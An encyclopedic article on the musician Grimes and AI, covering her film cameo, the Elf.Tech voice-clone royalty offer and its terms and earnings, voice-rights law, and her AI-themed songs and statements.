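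Dellinger is less flattering, describing the cameo as the latest attempt to lure people who spend too much time on X into a cinema. His view has some merit. Grimes and London made contact on X, and her scene also features Mike Majlak, whom Dellinger calls a hanger-on of the YouTuber Logan Paul. Casting two internet celebrities in one scene looks like a plan to get people to share the clip, though London may also have had an artistic reason to cast her.

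The film already had a large online audience without her. The article that announced her casting also reported 16 million trailer views, so most or all of those views came before people knew she was in it. Saatchi also told Takahashi that the trailer was among the year's five most viewed on the X account of Fandango, a cinema ticket seller. These are the producer's own numbers, and watching a trailer on a phone is free, but they suggest that the problem in London was selling tickets to people who already knew about the film.

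Grimes would be most useful if she brought in people outside that group. Dellinger notes that subscribers did much to make "Iron Lung" a hit, while "Obsession" and Kane Parsons's "Backrooms" reached much larger audiences beyond YouTube. A musician with her own following might help a film reach those audiences too.

Grimes is less likely to win over people who dislike AI films. Breihan and Dellinger both treat her involvement as predictable, because she already had a reputation as an AI enthusiast. A sceptical actor who changed his mind and joined the cast would have surprised other sceptics and might have persuaded them to take a look. gen-ai.news has a point that her participation lends the film credibility, but only on the question of consent. Someone who finds AI images ugly won't like them more because the person depicted agreed to them.

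It is unknown whether her name sold any tickets. The national opening was put off until January, so in December she could have drawn audiences to only one cinema, in North Hollywood.

### After the opening

The film's first day in the cinema produced news reports, not reviews. CBS News treated the opening as a milestone in Hollywood's struggle with AI. Camp, writing for the conservative site Townhall on Sunday 6 December, called the film a landmark in theatrical history whatever people end up thinking of it.

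In his headline, Camp asks what people are saying about the film, and he answers with three comments from its audience page on Rotten Tomatoes. One viewer found the film boring, with bad visuals, poor writing and no logic, and begged the filmmakers to "never do this again". Another called it bold and unsettling, and said that people who dismiss it as AI slop are "completely missing the point". The third, who likes AI content, thought it looked mostly beautiful but said its weak story made them sleepy.

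Camp warns that it's impossible to know whether these people attended. When he wrote, the film had played for about two days at a single cinema, so probably no more than a couple of thousand people could have bought a ticket. Far more people have strong feelings about AI films or Gossip Goblin, and some of them will review a film they haven't seen. Rotten Tomatoes marks a review as verified if it can confirm a ticket purchase, but Camp doesn't say whether these were verified. The sleepy viewer is the most believable, because they describe sitting in a theater and their opinion doesn't suit either side. The admirer may be genuine too, but their comment reads partly as a reply to the film's critics.

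Of the three, only the admirer mentions acting. They write that the voice actors and the effort put into each character and scene create a real connection. That praise includes Grimes as one of the voice actors, but nothing suggests that the writer had her in mind.

None of the three commenters names Grimes, and neither does Camp in his article, a month after her casting was the main news about the film. Three comments are too few to prove much, but the omission fits better with a short cameo than with a leading role in one of the four stories, which somebody would probably have mentioned.

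Camp expects critics to review the film when it opens widely on 22 January. To judge Grimes fairly, they will have to separate what they hear from what they see. They could listen to her scene with their eyes closed and compare her with whoever voices the dealer, since both actors had only their voices to work with.

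## The 2023 offer to share royalties on songs made with her AI voice

On 4 April 2023, an anonymous songwriter called Ghostwriter977 released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI vocals that imitated Drake and The Weeknd, neither of whom was involved. It became popular on TikTok in mid-April, and streaming services began removing it on 17 April. By then it had more than 625,000 plays on Spotify and 230,000 on YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music Group responds to 'fake Drake' AI track*.

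Both singers release their records through Universal Music Group. Universal told Music Business Worldwide that training AI on its artists' music violated its agreements and copyright law, and that platforms had a duty to stop people using their services to harm artists. Drake had already called another AI imitation, in which he seemed to rap an Ice Spice song, "the final straw".

On the evening of Sunday 23 April 2023, Grimes offered on Twitter to split the royalties 50-50 on any successful AI-generated song that used her voice, according to Michigan Public's *Grimes invites fans to make songs with an AI-generated version* (2023). Some accounts date the post to 24 April, which it already was in Europe. She said she would give the same deal to any artist she worked with, and that people could use her voice "without penalty" because she had no label.

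Grimes could make the offer because she had no record label. She had left Columbia Records that same month, according to The AI Musicpreneur's *Grimes*, a profile on a newsletter site. A record contract normally gives the label exclusive rights to an artist's new recordings, so a singer under contract would probably not be free to invite the public to make more.

### Elf.Tech and the company behind it

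A week after Grimes said that she and her team were making a program to simulate her voice, they released it as Elf.Tech, which she announced on 30 April. The website let anyone upload or record singing and get it back in her voice. She built it with CreateSafe, a Los Angeles studio whose chief executive, Daouda Leonard, is also her manager. Music Business Worldwide's *TuneCore partners with Grimes to distribute AI collaborations* lists a "Record Deal Simulator" among CreateSafe's earlier products, and Lady Gaga and Lil Nas X among its previous clients.

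CreateSafe stood to gain more than royalties from the offer, because Elf.Tech was the prototype for Triniti, a platform it was developing for cloning voices and distributing music. CreateSafe later raised $4.6 million to launch Triniti. Music Business Worldwide's *CreateSafe, the company behind Grimes AI, raises $4.6m in seed round* reports that Polychain Capital, a cryptocurrency investor, led the funding round and that Paris Hilton took part. Grimes joined CreateSafe's advisory board, according to ETCentric's *Voice Cloning Startup CreateSafe Introduces GenAI Platform*. Leonard was therefore promoting the offer both as Grimes's manager and as the head of a company with software to sell.

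### How the software changes a voice

Elf.Tech keeps what a person sang but makes it sound as if Grimes sang it, a process engineers call voice conversion. It doesn't write songs, and it can't sing from a lyric sheet. The producer Kito, who made the first official release with it, told NME that the AI needs a real human voice as a guide.

Developers begin with recordings of the singer they want to imitate. CreateSafe used recordings of Grimes's voice both untreated and with effects such as reverb, according to *Pop Star Invites AI Imitation*. TuneCore, the distributor that later joined the scheme, says she owned all of the material. This matters because labels often own an artist's released recordings. In training, the software typically reduces each recording to a description and then tries to rebuild the sound from it. After enough attempts, it can produce convincing singing in that voice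 from the description alone.

*A Comparative Study of Voice Conversion Models* (2023) describes a system of this general type, which represents a vocal by its speech sounds, pitch, loudness and singer's identity. When a user uploads a vocal, the software extracts these four features, replaces the user's identity with the target singer's, and generates new audio from the result. The tune, timing and emphasis all come from the user.

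This requires the software to separate the words from the voice singing them, which it never does perfectly, so some of the user's own tone leaks through. ETCentric reports that Triniti used a customised version of RVC, a popular tool. *AutoVisual Fusion Suite* (2024) explains that RVC reduces this leak by matching unfamiliar input to the closest sound in the training recordings. If a user sings "ah", the software finds the nearest "ah" that Grimes sang and moves the sound towards it.

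An international contest for singing voice conversion systems gives a rough idea of how well this worked in 2023. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that the best system in the 2023 contest sounded as natural as real singing. But listeners accepted its best imitations as the target singer only about 65% of the time, compared with 80% for genuine recordings. In the 2025 contest, five systems showed no statistically significant difference from real recordings on singer identity.

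The 2025 contest also tested how well the systems could change a singer's style, and none matched real singing. Violeta and colleagues found that breathy singing, slides between notes and vibrato were the hardest to reproduce. Grimes often sings in a high, breathy voice, so a copy of her tone leaves out much of what makes her recognisable unless the user can sing that way too. Someone else supplies the delivery on a GrimesAI song, whereas in London's film Grimes supplied it herself and software supplied the face.

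### The terms

Grimes's original post was vague about which royalties she meant. A song usually earns royalties on the composition, meaning the words and music, and on the master, a particular recording of it. Gizmodo reported that when she launched Elf.Tech, she asked for half of the master royalties in exchange for a featured-artist credit and distribution. The songwriters kept all the composition royalties.

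The written terms from CreateSafe give the musician ownership of the new recording. Grimes claims no part of it or of the composition, unless the song is a cover of one of hers. The musician agrees to share "an equal %" of the master royalties from streaming and from sales on blockchain marketplaces, including resales. In her post, Grimes had asked for a share only of "successful" songs, but the terms omit that word, so a musician whose song earned $4 would owe her $2.

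In March 2026, Grimes remembered the terms differently, telling *Interview* that "all publishing splits" could go 50-50 with fans (*This Is A Bigger Deal Than Jesus*, 2026). In the music industry, "publishing" refers to the rights to a song's composition. She was talking casually about a three-year-old project, so the written terms are the better guide.

Musicians could distribute a finished song through Elf.Tech for $9.99 a year. To use another distributor or a label, they first needed approval and a licence. TuneCore became an approved alternative on 12 June 2023. The company, owned by Believe in Paris, delivers songs to streaming services for musicians without a label. The idea came out of conversations at a music conference in Ibiza in late April, according to Record of the Day's *Tunecore partners with Createsafe using Grimes' Elf.Tech to facilitate collaboration*.

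To release a song this way, a musician converts a vocal to Grimes's AI voice on Elf.Tech, downloads it and builds a track around it. They then upload the track to TuneCore, for which they need one of its Unlimited subscriptions. They credit GrimesAI as a main or featured artist and add it to the song's payment settings as a collaborator with a 50% share. Grimes has to approve the song, and TuneCore checks the split and whether the song meets the streaming services' rules before sending it out.

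TuneCore applies the same 50% share whether a song uses the AI voice for a single line in the chorus or for the full lead vocal. It refuses songs that are entirely AI-generated and covers of copyrighted songs. It also refuses GrimesAI vocals made with other software unless Elf.Tech has approved them. Musicians can't register the songs with Content ID, YouTube's automated system for finding copies of a recording. TuneCore doesn't explain why, but hundreds of tracks with the same artificial voice might well trigger false matches.

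At first Grimes planned to refuse very little. In posts that Michigan Public quotes, she said she might use copyright takedowns only for "rly rly toxic lyrics". She didn't want to be responsible for a Nazi anthem unless it was somehow a joke, preferred to avoid politics, and thought she might object to an anti-abortion song if it went viral. She thought a small meme among friends would probably be fine. At the launch she asked people to "be tasteful" and added "baby murder songs" to the songs she would ban, according to Hot Press' *Canadian singer and producer Grimes has unveiled new AI software*.

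The TuneCore arrangement gave her a much broader veto, because it required her approval for each song and listed no conditions under which she had to give it. In seven weeks the offer had changed from an open invitation ("feel free") to something close to an ordinary licence. Most musicians who meant to release a song probably didn't mind, since their songs were unlikely to be offensive.

### Where $10,000 would go

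Suppose a GrimesAI song earns $10,000 in master royalties in a year, after streaming services take their cut. If the musician distributed it through Elf.Tech, Grimes gets $5,000 and the musician gets $5,000, or $4,990.01 after the $9.99 fee. The terms list no other commission.

Triniti charges $9.99 per song per year, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Triniti Wants To Make You A Superstar*, so distributing ten songs would cost $99.90 a year. A musician using TuneCore would keep their $5,000 half minus the subscription price. If three people made the song and shared that half equally, each would get about $1,667 before fees. The split of Grimes's half between her and CreateSafe isn't public. A music manager often takes a commission of 15% to 20%, which would be $750 to $1,000 of a $5,000 half.

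If the musician had sung the song in their own voice and earned the same amount, they would have kept the whole $10,000. Using GrimesAI therefore makes financial sense only if her voice at least doubles what the song earns. That is quite likely for an unknown musician with a few hundred listeners, but less likely for an established producer who already has a good singer.

Few of these songs can have earned close to $10,000. The BBC estimated that "Heart on My Sleeve" made at least $1,888 from about 600,000 Spotify streams, or roughly a third of a cent each. At that rate, a song needs about 3.2 million streams to earn $10,000. The most-streamed release on the GrimesAI profile, "Hardcore", had 1.19 million Spotify streams by June 2026, according to The AI Musicpreneur. Those streams would be worth about $3,700, or $1,850 for each side, and other services would add a little more.

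### What people made with it

By 24 May 2023, less than four weeks after the launch, users had made more than 15,000 vocal tracks with the tool and submitted more than 300 finished songs to streaming services, according to New York Times figures cited in *Pop Star Invites AI Imitation*. That is about one song for every 50 vocal tracks, presumably because most people were just curious to hear themselves as Grimes. The figures count recordings, so they don't show how many people took part.

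The count had passed 1,000 songs by the end of the year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Grimes partner CreateSafe inks AI music creation and distribution partnership with SOUNDS.STUDIO*. VICE's *Grimes drops new single from the perspective of AI* reported that Grimes also made more than 200 GrimesAI tracks available through Slip.stream, a royalty-free music platform.

The best-known of the songs is still the first official one, Kito's "Cold Touch", released on 17 May 2023. Kito, an Australian producer based in Los Angeles, had a London studio session booked with the songwriters Nina Nesbitt and Fred Ball just after Grimes posted her invitation, and suggested they try it. They wrote the song from the point of view of an AI trying to understand love. Nesbitt sang it, and Elf.Tech turned her voice into Grimes's. Kito produced the track at a friend's kitchen table and posted a clip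 online. Grimes saw it and described it as "transhumanist industrial Taylor Swift with a smattering of happy hardcore".

"Cold Touch" is good evidence that the conversion worked. Mixmag's *Kito and Grimes share new AI collaborative track made using "Elf.Tech"* said it was hard to miss Grimes's ethereal voice on the song, though it also reported that someone else sang the original vocals. The writer knew whose voice to expect, which makes it easier to hear.

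The AI Musicpreneur lists three later releases: Gigamesh's "The Precipice" from September 2023, 3LAU's "For You" from January 2024 and "Hardcore" from May 2024. 3LAU's publicity billed "For You" as the first song built from two AI voice clones. None of the three attracted nearly as much attention as "Heart on My Sleeve", but unlike that song, they were allowed to stay online.

In June 2026 the Spotify profile for GrimesAI, Grimes's official clone, had 168 releases and about 38,000 monthly listeners, roughly half of one per cent of the 7.9 million on her own profile. People had submitted 300 songs in the first month alone. Grimes or the distributors may have turned many of them down, and others may have disappeared when their makers stopped paying an annual fee.

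Nobody involved has published what the songs earned. Looking back on the offer in Interview magazine, Grimes called it more of "an economic experiment" and said a white paper was on its way because it was "a pretty good business model".

If all 168 releases were singles and each had done as well as "Hardcore", the most popular, Spotify would have paid about $630,000 for them, and Grimes's half would be about $315,000. The real total must be far lower, and even this rough upper limit is much less than the $4.6 million that investors put into CreateSafe. The offer was probably worth more as a demonstration of the software than as a way of selling songs.

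It isn't clear whether Elf.Tech still works for new users. In June 2026, The AI Musicpreneur described it in the present tense as a free tool with the same 50% terms, but the newest song it lists from the scheme is "Hardcore", which was then two years old. It also notes that the social media links on the GrimesAI profile lead to someone else's account. The catalogue was still online, but Grimes doesn't seem to have been paying it much attention.

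### Holly+ and the Warner deals

The American composer Holly Herndon let people use her voice before Grimes did, launching what she called her "deepfake twin", Holly+, in 2021. The music college LCCM's *Grimes encourages people to use her voice in AI generated tracks* pointed this out and recommended that Grimes take a look at Holly+. According to Hot Press, the two tools used similar technology. Users could upload any audio to Holly+, including an instrumental piece, and hear Herndon's voice perform it.

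The main difference was who made the decisions. Herndon set up a members' organisation to help decide which works would become official Holly+ releases, while Grimes approved songs herself and published a simple royalty split. Her version was easier for a pop producer to understand and offered a way to release songs on Spotify, which probably explains why it attracted many more songs in its first weeks than an art project was likely to.

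The big labels accepted licensing later. Warner Music Group, one of the companies that sued the AI music generators Suno and Udio in 2024, settled with both in late 2025, according to *Grimes says AI can make music* (Herrera, 2026). When Warner announced its agreement with Suno, it said its artists could choose whether to let the service use their voices in new AI-generated songs.

The deal between Warner and Suno applies Grimes's principle of consent through a label. Warner artists can say yes or no, but the two companies negotiated the deal and announced it without a public rate like her 50%. Suno already has a large number of people making songs on its service, which Elf.Tech lacked. Grimes had to persuade musicians to come to a website, find a singer and finish a track themselves.

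### Why a voice is not protected like a recording

Copyright protects a recording because it is a fixed set of sounds, but it doesn't protect the singer's voice. In the United States, anyone may record a close imitation of another singer without infringing the copyright in that singer's recordings, as long as they don't copy the actual sounds. They still need the right to use the song.

This caused Universal some difficulty with "Heart on My Sleeve", since it didn't own the song and the vocals were imitations. The Verge found that Universal may have had the song removed from YouTube because it opened with a "producer tag", a short spoken phrase that identifies the producer Metro Boomin. If so, the tag gave Universal a stronger claim than the imitation of Drake's voice did. Universal also argued that training an AI on its recordings means copying them without permission, but that argument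 is about how the software was made rather than how the song sounds.

Protection for voices comes mostly from laws about identity, which vary from state to state. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler won a US appeals court ruling after Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. Herrera notes that one of the clearest of these laws, Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, makes a person's voice a protected property right. The act had not yet passed when Grimes made her offer in 2023.

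The British law firm Lewis Silkin's *Deepfake dilemma* (2023) considered who would own the copyright in a GrimesAI vocal. The user could have the better claim, as the person who arranged for the recording to be made, although Grimes's tool was arguably just as necessary. The firm thought it highly unlikely that she could claim any copyright in an imitation of her made with other software.

Lewis Silkin also thought that Grimes might need to own rights in the vocal to enforce her rules on content, for example through terms in which users signed those rights over to her. But CreateSafe's terms leave the recording with the user. Grimes had threatened to use copyright takedowns against songs in which she would own no copyright, and she soon said she wasn't sure she could legally ask for songs to come down.

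Fortune (2023) reports that Grimes said in the same thread as her offer that she liked the idea of "killing copyright", and LCCM asked whether a 50-50 split didn't rely on copyright. It doesn't strictly have to, because people who sign up to Elf.Tech agree to its terms, and she could claim her half under that contract even without owning the recording. But the contract binds only people who agree to it, so someone who trained a clone on her albums without signing up would owe her nothing under its terms, though a state's voice law might still give her a claim.

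In practice she relied on the distributors. TuneCore can refuse a song, or have it taken down if the musician later changes the split, without going to court. This works well for songs that make money, because they have to pass through a distributor, but not for offensive songs posted for free on social media, which worried her most.

Grimes answers people who say she can't control the clones by saying she couldn't before either. She told an audience in Aspen in June 2026 that she sees sharing her voice as a way to feel free when voice cloning is already happening, Herrera reports. That is a sensible reason to offer an official version, but it doesn't show that people will use it when an unofficial one costs them nothing.

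### Too much Grimes, and who else could do it

An artist who lets everybody use her voice also risks being overshadowed by other people's songs. Leonard responds that such songs are fan art. In Rolling Stone India's *You Are Grimes Now*, he asked how a cloned voice differed from the art that fans make, and sometimes sell, about "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars".

A good voice clone can sound as if the artist made the song herself, whereas nobody mistakes a drawing of Harry Potter for a page by J. K. Rowling. Kito raised this worry with NME about people who copy a voice without permission. She said that so much of a person's identity is attached to their voice, and that an imitator can't know what the real artist is planning to release. Leonard agrees with her about unauthorized copying, and supported the removal of the fake Drake song because nobody had consented to it.

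Releasing the songs under the name GrimesAI avoids most of the confusion, because they appear on a separate profile and listeners can see that the voice is artificial. The clone hasn't overshadowed her own work, but this is partly because so few people wanted to hear it. It has 38,000 monthly listeners, and a more popular clone would be a much harder test of this approach.

Critics also said that Grimes could take a risk that other artists couldn't. Levy, who interviewed her for WIRED in 2023, reported the complaint that the offer was easier to make for someone "underground-ish" than for Beyoncé. He also quoted Leonard, who had told Rolling Stone that "you don't hear Grimes that much anyway". Beyoncé has far more to lose if strangers release hundreds of songs in her voice, and more people would try to do it.

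The offer would be just as hard for an unknown singer to copy. No one would take up the same terms, because a voice is worth half the royalties only if listeners recognise it. Grimes was famous enough for fans to want her voice and independent enough to let them use it, and she had other income if the experiment failed. Few musicians are in that position. CreateSafe hoped Triniti would bring the same tools to other artists, but those artists would still need an audience.

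Every GrimesAI vocal needs a person to sing it first, so the technology creates some work for session singers. But TuneCore's rules give GrimesAI half of the recording royalties and a credit on every song, and leave the guide singer to negotiate with the musician over the rest. Nesbitt co-wrote "Cold Touch", so she can also earn from the composition. A session singer who didn't co-write the song might get only a fee for a performance that listeners would hear as Grimes.

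## AI in her songs, characters and products

Grimes has written songs about AI since 2018, but she has rarely used AI to make her own music. Reporters and fans have sometimes mistaken her songs about AI for songs made with it.

### "We Appreciate Power"

"We Appreciate Power" came out on 29 November 2018 and was Grimes's first new song since "Art Angels", according to Hypebeast's *Grimes Shares Her New Song "We Appreciate Power"* (2018). It is a heavy industrial rock song with a guest singer, HANA. The two sing as a girl group that makes propaganda for AI and uses music, dance, sex and fashion to win people over. 4AD, her label at the time, said the idea came from Moranbong, an all-female North Korean band.

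The label's announcement joked that just hearing the song would count as support for AI and make the machines less likely to delete the listener's children. The joke resembles Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help build it. Grimes and Musk met through a joke about the same idea, according to Salon's *Grimes ushers in a new era of internet infestation* (2025).

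This song is about AI but was not made with it. 4AD credits Grimes with writing, producing and performing it, and she directed the lyric video with her brother, Mac Boucher. In 2018, no ordinary music software could have generated a convincing rock song with vocals.

Berman (2020) admired the song, and its chorus had been in her head on and off for 15 months when she reviewed Grimes's next album, "Miss Anthropocene", in *Grimes Tried to Make a Soundtrack for the End of the World*. She found the album timid by comparison and was sorry that Grimes had left the song off it. She was unsettled that Grimes didn't seem entirely opposed to being ruled by machines. The lyrics are so exaggerated that they work as a parody of propaganda, but Grimes may also have half meant them.

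### WarNymph and the lullaby

In early 2020, while pregnant with her first child, Grimes introduced WarNymph, a digital character with a version of her face. She said a digital body would let her keep working when she couldn't do photo shoots, and WarNymph appeared in her place in The Face magazine. A year later, she and Mac Boucher sold a collection of WarNymph images and videos for about $5.8 million as NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns something.

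WarNymph, often mentioned alongside Grimes's AI projects, seems to have been ordinary computer graphics, which artists modelled and animated as they would a video game character. She put Grimes's face on screen without Grimes having to be filmed, as Alda did with generative AI.

In October 2020, Grimes released "AI Lullaby", made using AI, with Endel, an app that generates background sound for sleeping or relaxing. The Fader's *Grimes announces "AI Lullaby"* (2020) reports that her baby inspired the lullaby and that it would stay in the iPhone app until 23 December.

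Grimes recorded loops, beats, field sounds and her own auto-tuned singing, according to Apple's *Grimes Composes a Lullaby Just for You*. Stereogum's *Grimes Releases AI Lullaby To Help You Sleep Or Relax* says these recordings had to meet Endel's requirements for sound that helps people sleep. Endel's software then combined them while the app was playing. The result changed with the listener's location, the weather and the daylight, according to the company's description in Uproxx's *Grimes Has Teamed Up With Mood Music App Endel*.

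Endel's system is a looser kind of AI than the software behind London's film. It seems to have arranged sounds that Grimes had already made rather than generating new ones. She called the result "live remixing of ambient music by robots for babies". Endel's chief executive, Oleg Stavitsky, told Apple that Grimes never knew what would come out. She had therefore let software determine how her voice was used more than two years before Elf.Tech, although she had sung every note herself.

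### "I Wanna Be Software" and a talking toy

In 2023 Grimes released "I Wanna Be Software" with Illangelo, a producer best known for The Weeknd's early records. The song is about computers, and it came out a few months after she launched her voice clone, which Stereogum mentioned in its short post about the single. There is no report that she or Illangelo used AI to make the song.

In December of that year, the startup Curio announced a line of talking soft toys for young children, including a small rocket called Grok. Grimes voiced the rocket and advised the company. When a child speaks to the toy, a language model generates a reply, which the toy speaks aloud. Curio said the name was short for "Grocket" and was unrelated to Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI had launched a month earlier.

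Grok the toy depends on AI more than anything else Grimes has put her name to. It generates its answers during the conversation, so she can't have recorded them all in advance. Curio presumably built an artificial voice from recordings of her, which would make the toy more like GrimesAI than Alda, whose lines she spoke herself.

### "Artificial Angels"

Grimes released "Artificial Angels" on 17 October 2025. The song is about AI, and she used a little AI to make it. It is electroclash, a style that mixes dance music with a rough, punkish attitude. She sings most of it as a machine that can't die and wants only its own annihilation. A menacing whisper opens and closes the song with the line "This is what it feels like to be hunted by something smarter than you".

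Grant Boutin and Vadakin co-produced the song, according to *Grimes Reveals New Song "Artificial Angels" Written from the Perspective of AI* (Ragusa, 2025). Grimes calls Vadakin her "Atticus Ross", after the producer who makes film scores with Trent Reznor of Nine Inch Nails. She made the cover herself, as a collage of memes and comments about her, including one from 2021 that accuses her of being in her "cringe fascist era".

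The evidence for AI in the song is a post, quoted in *This is what it feels like to be hunted by something smarter* (Simpson, 2025), in which Grimes said that the AI was only "the voice at the beginning and the end". She had some reason to understate how much she used, since many of her fans dislike AI music. But she could have said nothing if she had wanted to hide it, and a whisper that sounds like a machine is a likely place to use AI.

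It is less clear how she made the whisper. Ragusa calls the voice "AI-altered", which would mean that somebody performed the line and software changed the sound, as Elf.Tech does. Salon calls it "AI-generated", which would mean that software spoke the line from text. Her post is consistent with either description. Salon's view that the voice was deliberately primitive matches her complaint in the same post that most AI music apps had removed the strange glitches she liked.

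AI altered one repeated line in Grimes' single "Artificial Angels", but ARY News' *Grimes faces backlash on over-engineered AI-inspired single 'Artificial Angels'* (2025) says the single has "heavily AI-altered vocals", which implies that software changed all the singing. A fan also exaggerated her use of AI, praising her for pushing music's technological boundaries with it and attacking the critic Anthony Fantano for policing anyone who has anything to do with it. According to VICE, Grimes replied that she had little use for AI in making normal music.

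The video followed three days later. According to Borlando's *Anime army girls, cave people, fake weapons, and more*, Grimes directed and edited it with help from KNGMKR and Charles Williams. Vadakin plays one of the cavemen, who fall in love with animated women and drones. Grimes smokes an "acceptance" cigarette from a packet with OpenAI's name on it and uses a bow and arrow to hunt a pastel-coloured artificial version of herself. Some of the animated women dance at a North Korean military parade, which recalls the band that inspired "We Appreciate Power".

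Grimes's statement about the whisper covers only the song, and the video probably contains more AI. Salon recognised the virtual companions from Musk's chatbot among the dancers, and thought the establishing shots looked like a demonstration reel for generative AI. Borlando saw the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, bouncing around while Grimes danced in front of a green screen. Sora's app put a moving logo on videos made with it, so some of the footage may have come from there. Grimes could also have added the logo as a joke, which would suit a video full of fake advertisements. Grimes and Vadakin performed in the video, and she says elsewhere that she has made AI images for fun, but there is no shot-by-shot list of what was generated with software.

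ARY News describes a backlash against the song but quotes only two anonymous fans, and says many others praised it. One thought her music now sounded "more engineered than inspired", and the other compared it to a mixtape from our AI overlords. Ragusa liked the song, calling it a creepy tale disguised as a "dance pop banger", and Borlando found the video goofy and provocative.

Salon's writer gave "Artificial Angels" the longest and most interesting response, comparing watching the video to thinking you have seen a cockroach in your kitchen. The writer accused Grimes of cheapening "Art Angels" by echoing its title, but said the new song captures how unpleasant it is to be online in 2025. The writer suspected that the discomfort is intentional and that the "all-out AI assault" is not in earnest.

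That reading is fair to the video but less fair to the song, because people wrote and performed nearly all of it. Listeners who dislike "Artificial Angels" for sounding mechanical are mostly objecting to choices Grimes and her producers made.

### "Psy Opera"

Grimes's next album, "Psy Opera", is largely about AI, but she says that only one of its songs uses any. In March 2026 she told Interview that people had misunderstood her and that she doesn't use generative AI in her music. Stereogum's *Grimes Teases New Album Psy Opera, Claims She Doesn't Use Generative AI* was sceptical, noting that she then "did confess" to using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for some lyrics. The whisper in "Artificial Angels", from only five months earlier, was another exception. Her denial roughly describes how she usually works, but it isn't literally true.

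"The Light Ages", a track on the album, began as a poem Grimes wrote around autumn 2024, about a year and a half before the science fiction writer Nnedi Okorafor interviewed her. She hadn't released it by early December 2026. Okorafor had heard an unfinished version of the album and picked out a line in which the speaker, presumably an AI that has outlived us, promises to write humanity's story once human hearts stop beating. Grimes said she was thinking about human extinction and hoped that machines on good terms with us might use our DNA to bring people back. She was answering a question about this one poem, but Stereogum later presented her answer as an explanation of the whole album.

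Another track, "Eve Is Online", borrows a line about cyborgs from the philosopher Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto". Grimes is also working on "First Contact", a documentary about whether machines are conscious. She hasn't said whether she is using AI to make it.

Grimes made the first single, "Accelerando", with Vadakin, and it came out on 9 October 2026. The title is both the musical term for speeding up and the name of a Charles Stross novel about runaway technology, which she may well have had in mind. Stereogum's *Grimes Releases "Accelerando"* (2026) said the song fell short of her best work but was a reminder of why she had become so famous.

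A trailer for the album had appeared two days earlier. Grimes posted that a team of 70 people had made it over many months, and asked others not to diminish their labour or mislabel them. About a minute later, judging by the posts' ID numbers, she wrote that the only AI was in the song "Deepseek". A large team doesn't rule out AI, since London also points to the size of his crew. Her direct statement that the trailer has no AI is better evidence, but nobody outside the team has confirmed it.

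Grimes told Interview that her team planned to use AI in the video for the album's "first song", which is probably "Accelerando", but that she cut the AI dancers because she sees dancing as a fundamental form of human expression. She admitted that the video looked much worse without them.

On 20 November she released two more songs. In "Killing God With Computers" an AI tries to understand love, desire and its own existence, according to Teco Apple's *Grimes lança as faixas "KILLING GOD WITH COMPUTERS" e "DEEPSEEK"* (2026), a Brazilian report. The singer Elley Duhé performs most of the song, and Grimes is barely on it. Vermeer (2026), in *Grimes Shares Two New Songs, One Built With DeepSeek*, describes it as Grimes in her familiar style, enthusiastic about technology. That description doesn't seem to fit a dark song performed mostly by someone else. AI is again only the subject, and Grimes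 and Vadakin wrote and produced the song.

### "Deepseek"

The other song, "Deepseek", is the clearest case of AI writing part of a Grimes release. She sings as the chatbot, opening with "If I were alive, I'd resent you". She posted in October that the song "contains opinions and lyrics from Deepseek", according to Stereogum's *Grimes Shares AI-Assisted Song* (2026).

It isn't clear how she got the words. Stereogum's earlier reports imply that she used the chatbot to help her write, but AceShowbiz's *Grimes Premieres 'DEEPSEEK' Ballad Arranged by Billy Corgan* (2026) says she read a DeepSeek poem that had gone viral and worked it into a song. AceShowbiz produced that article with AI assistance, but it gives more detail than Stereogum's reports. Felicio's *Grimes lança clipe de "DEEPSEEK" com versos criados por IA chinesa* (2026) also says she adapted several lines from a poem. She most likely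 started with the poem, though she may also have asked the chatbot questions. She hasn't said which lines are hers.

People did the rest of the work. Grimes sang the song and wrote and produced it with Vadakin. Billy Corgan of the Smashing Pumpkins arranged it for orchestra, in a style AceShowbiz compares to the ballads on his band's 1995 album "Mellon Collie and the Infinite Sadness". The director Cho Gi-Seok, who also made the "Accelerando" video, filmed this one in his native South Korea with the choreographer Yehyo Seung. He and Grimes shared the creative direction and editing. Stereogum's description, "AI-assisted", is therefore fair, but Vermeer's headline that the song was "built with" DeepSeek overstates the software's role.

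Vermeer asks a good question about who deserves credit, and who is responsible, when a song's words come from a system with no stake in them. By his account, Grimes has so far shared the writing credit with Vadakin and said openly where the words came from, which is more honest than using the lines without mentioning their source. The US Copyright Office doesn't register text that a machine wrote by itself, so anyone in America could probably reuse DeepSeek's own lines, though not the tune or whatever Grimes wrote around them.

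If the words did come from a viral poem, someone typed the prompt that produced it, and none of these reports names that person. Grimes wanted half the recording royalties from songs that used her voice, but there is no sign that she has offered the prompt's author anything.

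## What Grimes has said about AI and artists

In November 2019, Grimes predicted that AI would end human art. She was a guest on Mindscape, a podcast by the physicist Sean Carroll. When Carroll mentioned a Sony program that helps people write melodies, she said she felt this was "the end of art. Human art." Seven years later, Dellinger nonetheless called her an "AI art booster (or at least optimist) from the jump".

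She was talking about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do whatever a human mind can. She thought AI might master science and art within ten years, but more likely in 20 or 30. She said it would then imitate human emotions, recognise real innovation better than people do, and eventually make art for itself. Grimes called this great and bad, and said that perhaps being among the last artists ever "feels fun".

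Carroll doubted that an AI would want to do anything, since it has no body and never gets hungry or bored. He said his computer doesn't complain when he leaves it alone. Grimes thought self-awareness would give an AI a motive. Both admitted they weren't experts.

Grimes had tried cloning her voice more than three years before Elf.Tech. With her friend Matt Aimonetti, she fed an AI scripts from meditation apps, and later Kim Kardashian's Instagram posts, and had a deepfake of her voice read what it wrote. She liked the results because they were dark and disjointed.

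### The row over live music

Other musicians were angrier about her remark that live music would be "obsolete soon". Exclaim! reported that she expected AI to make it obsolete, but in the podcast she blamed audiences. She said that people were drifting towards a "clean, finished, fake world", and that DJs were cheaper to put on and earned more than "real musicians". She also admitted that she hated the risk of failing in front of a giant crowd.

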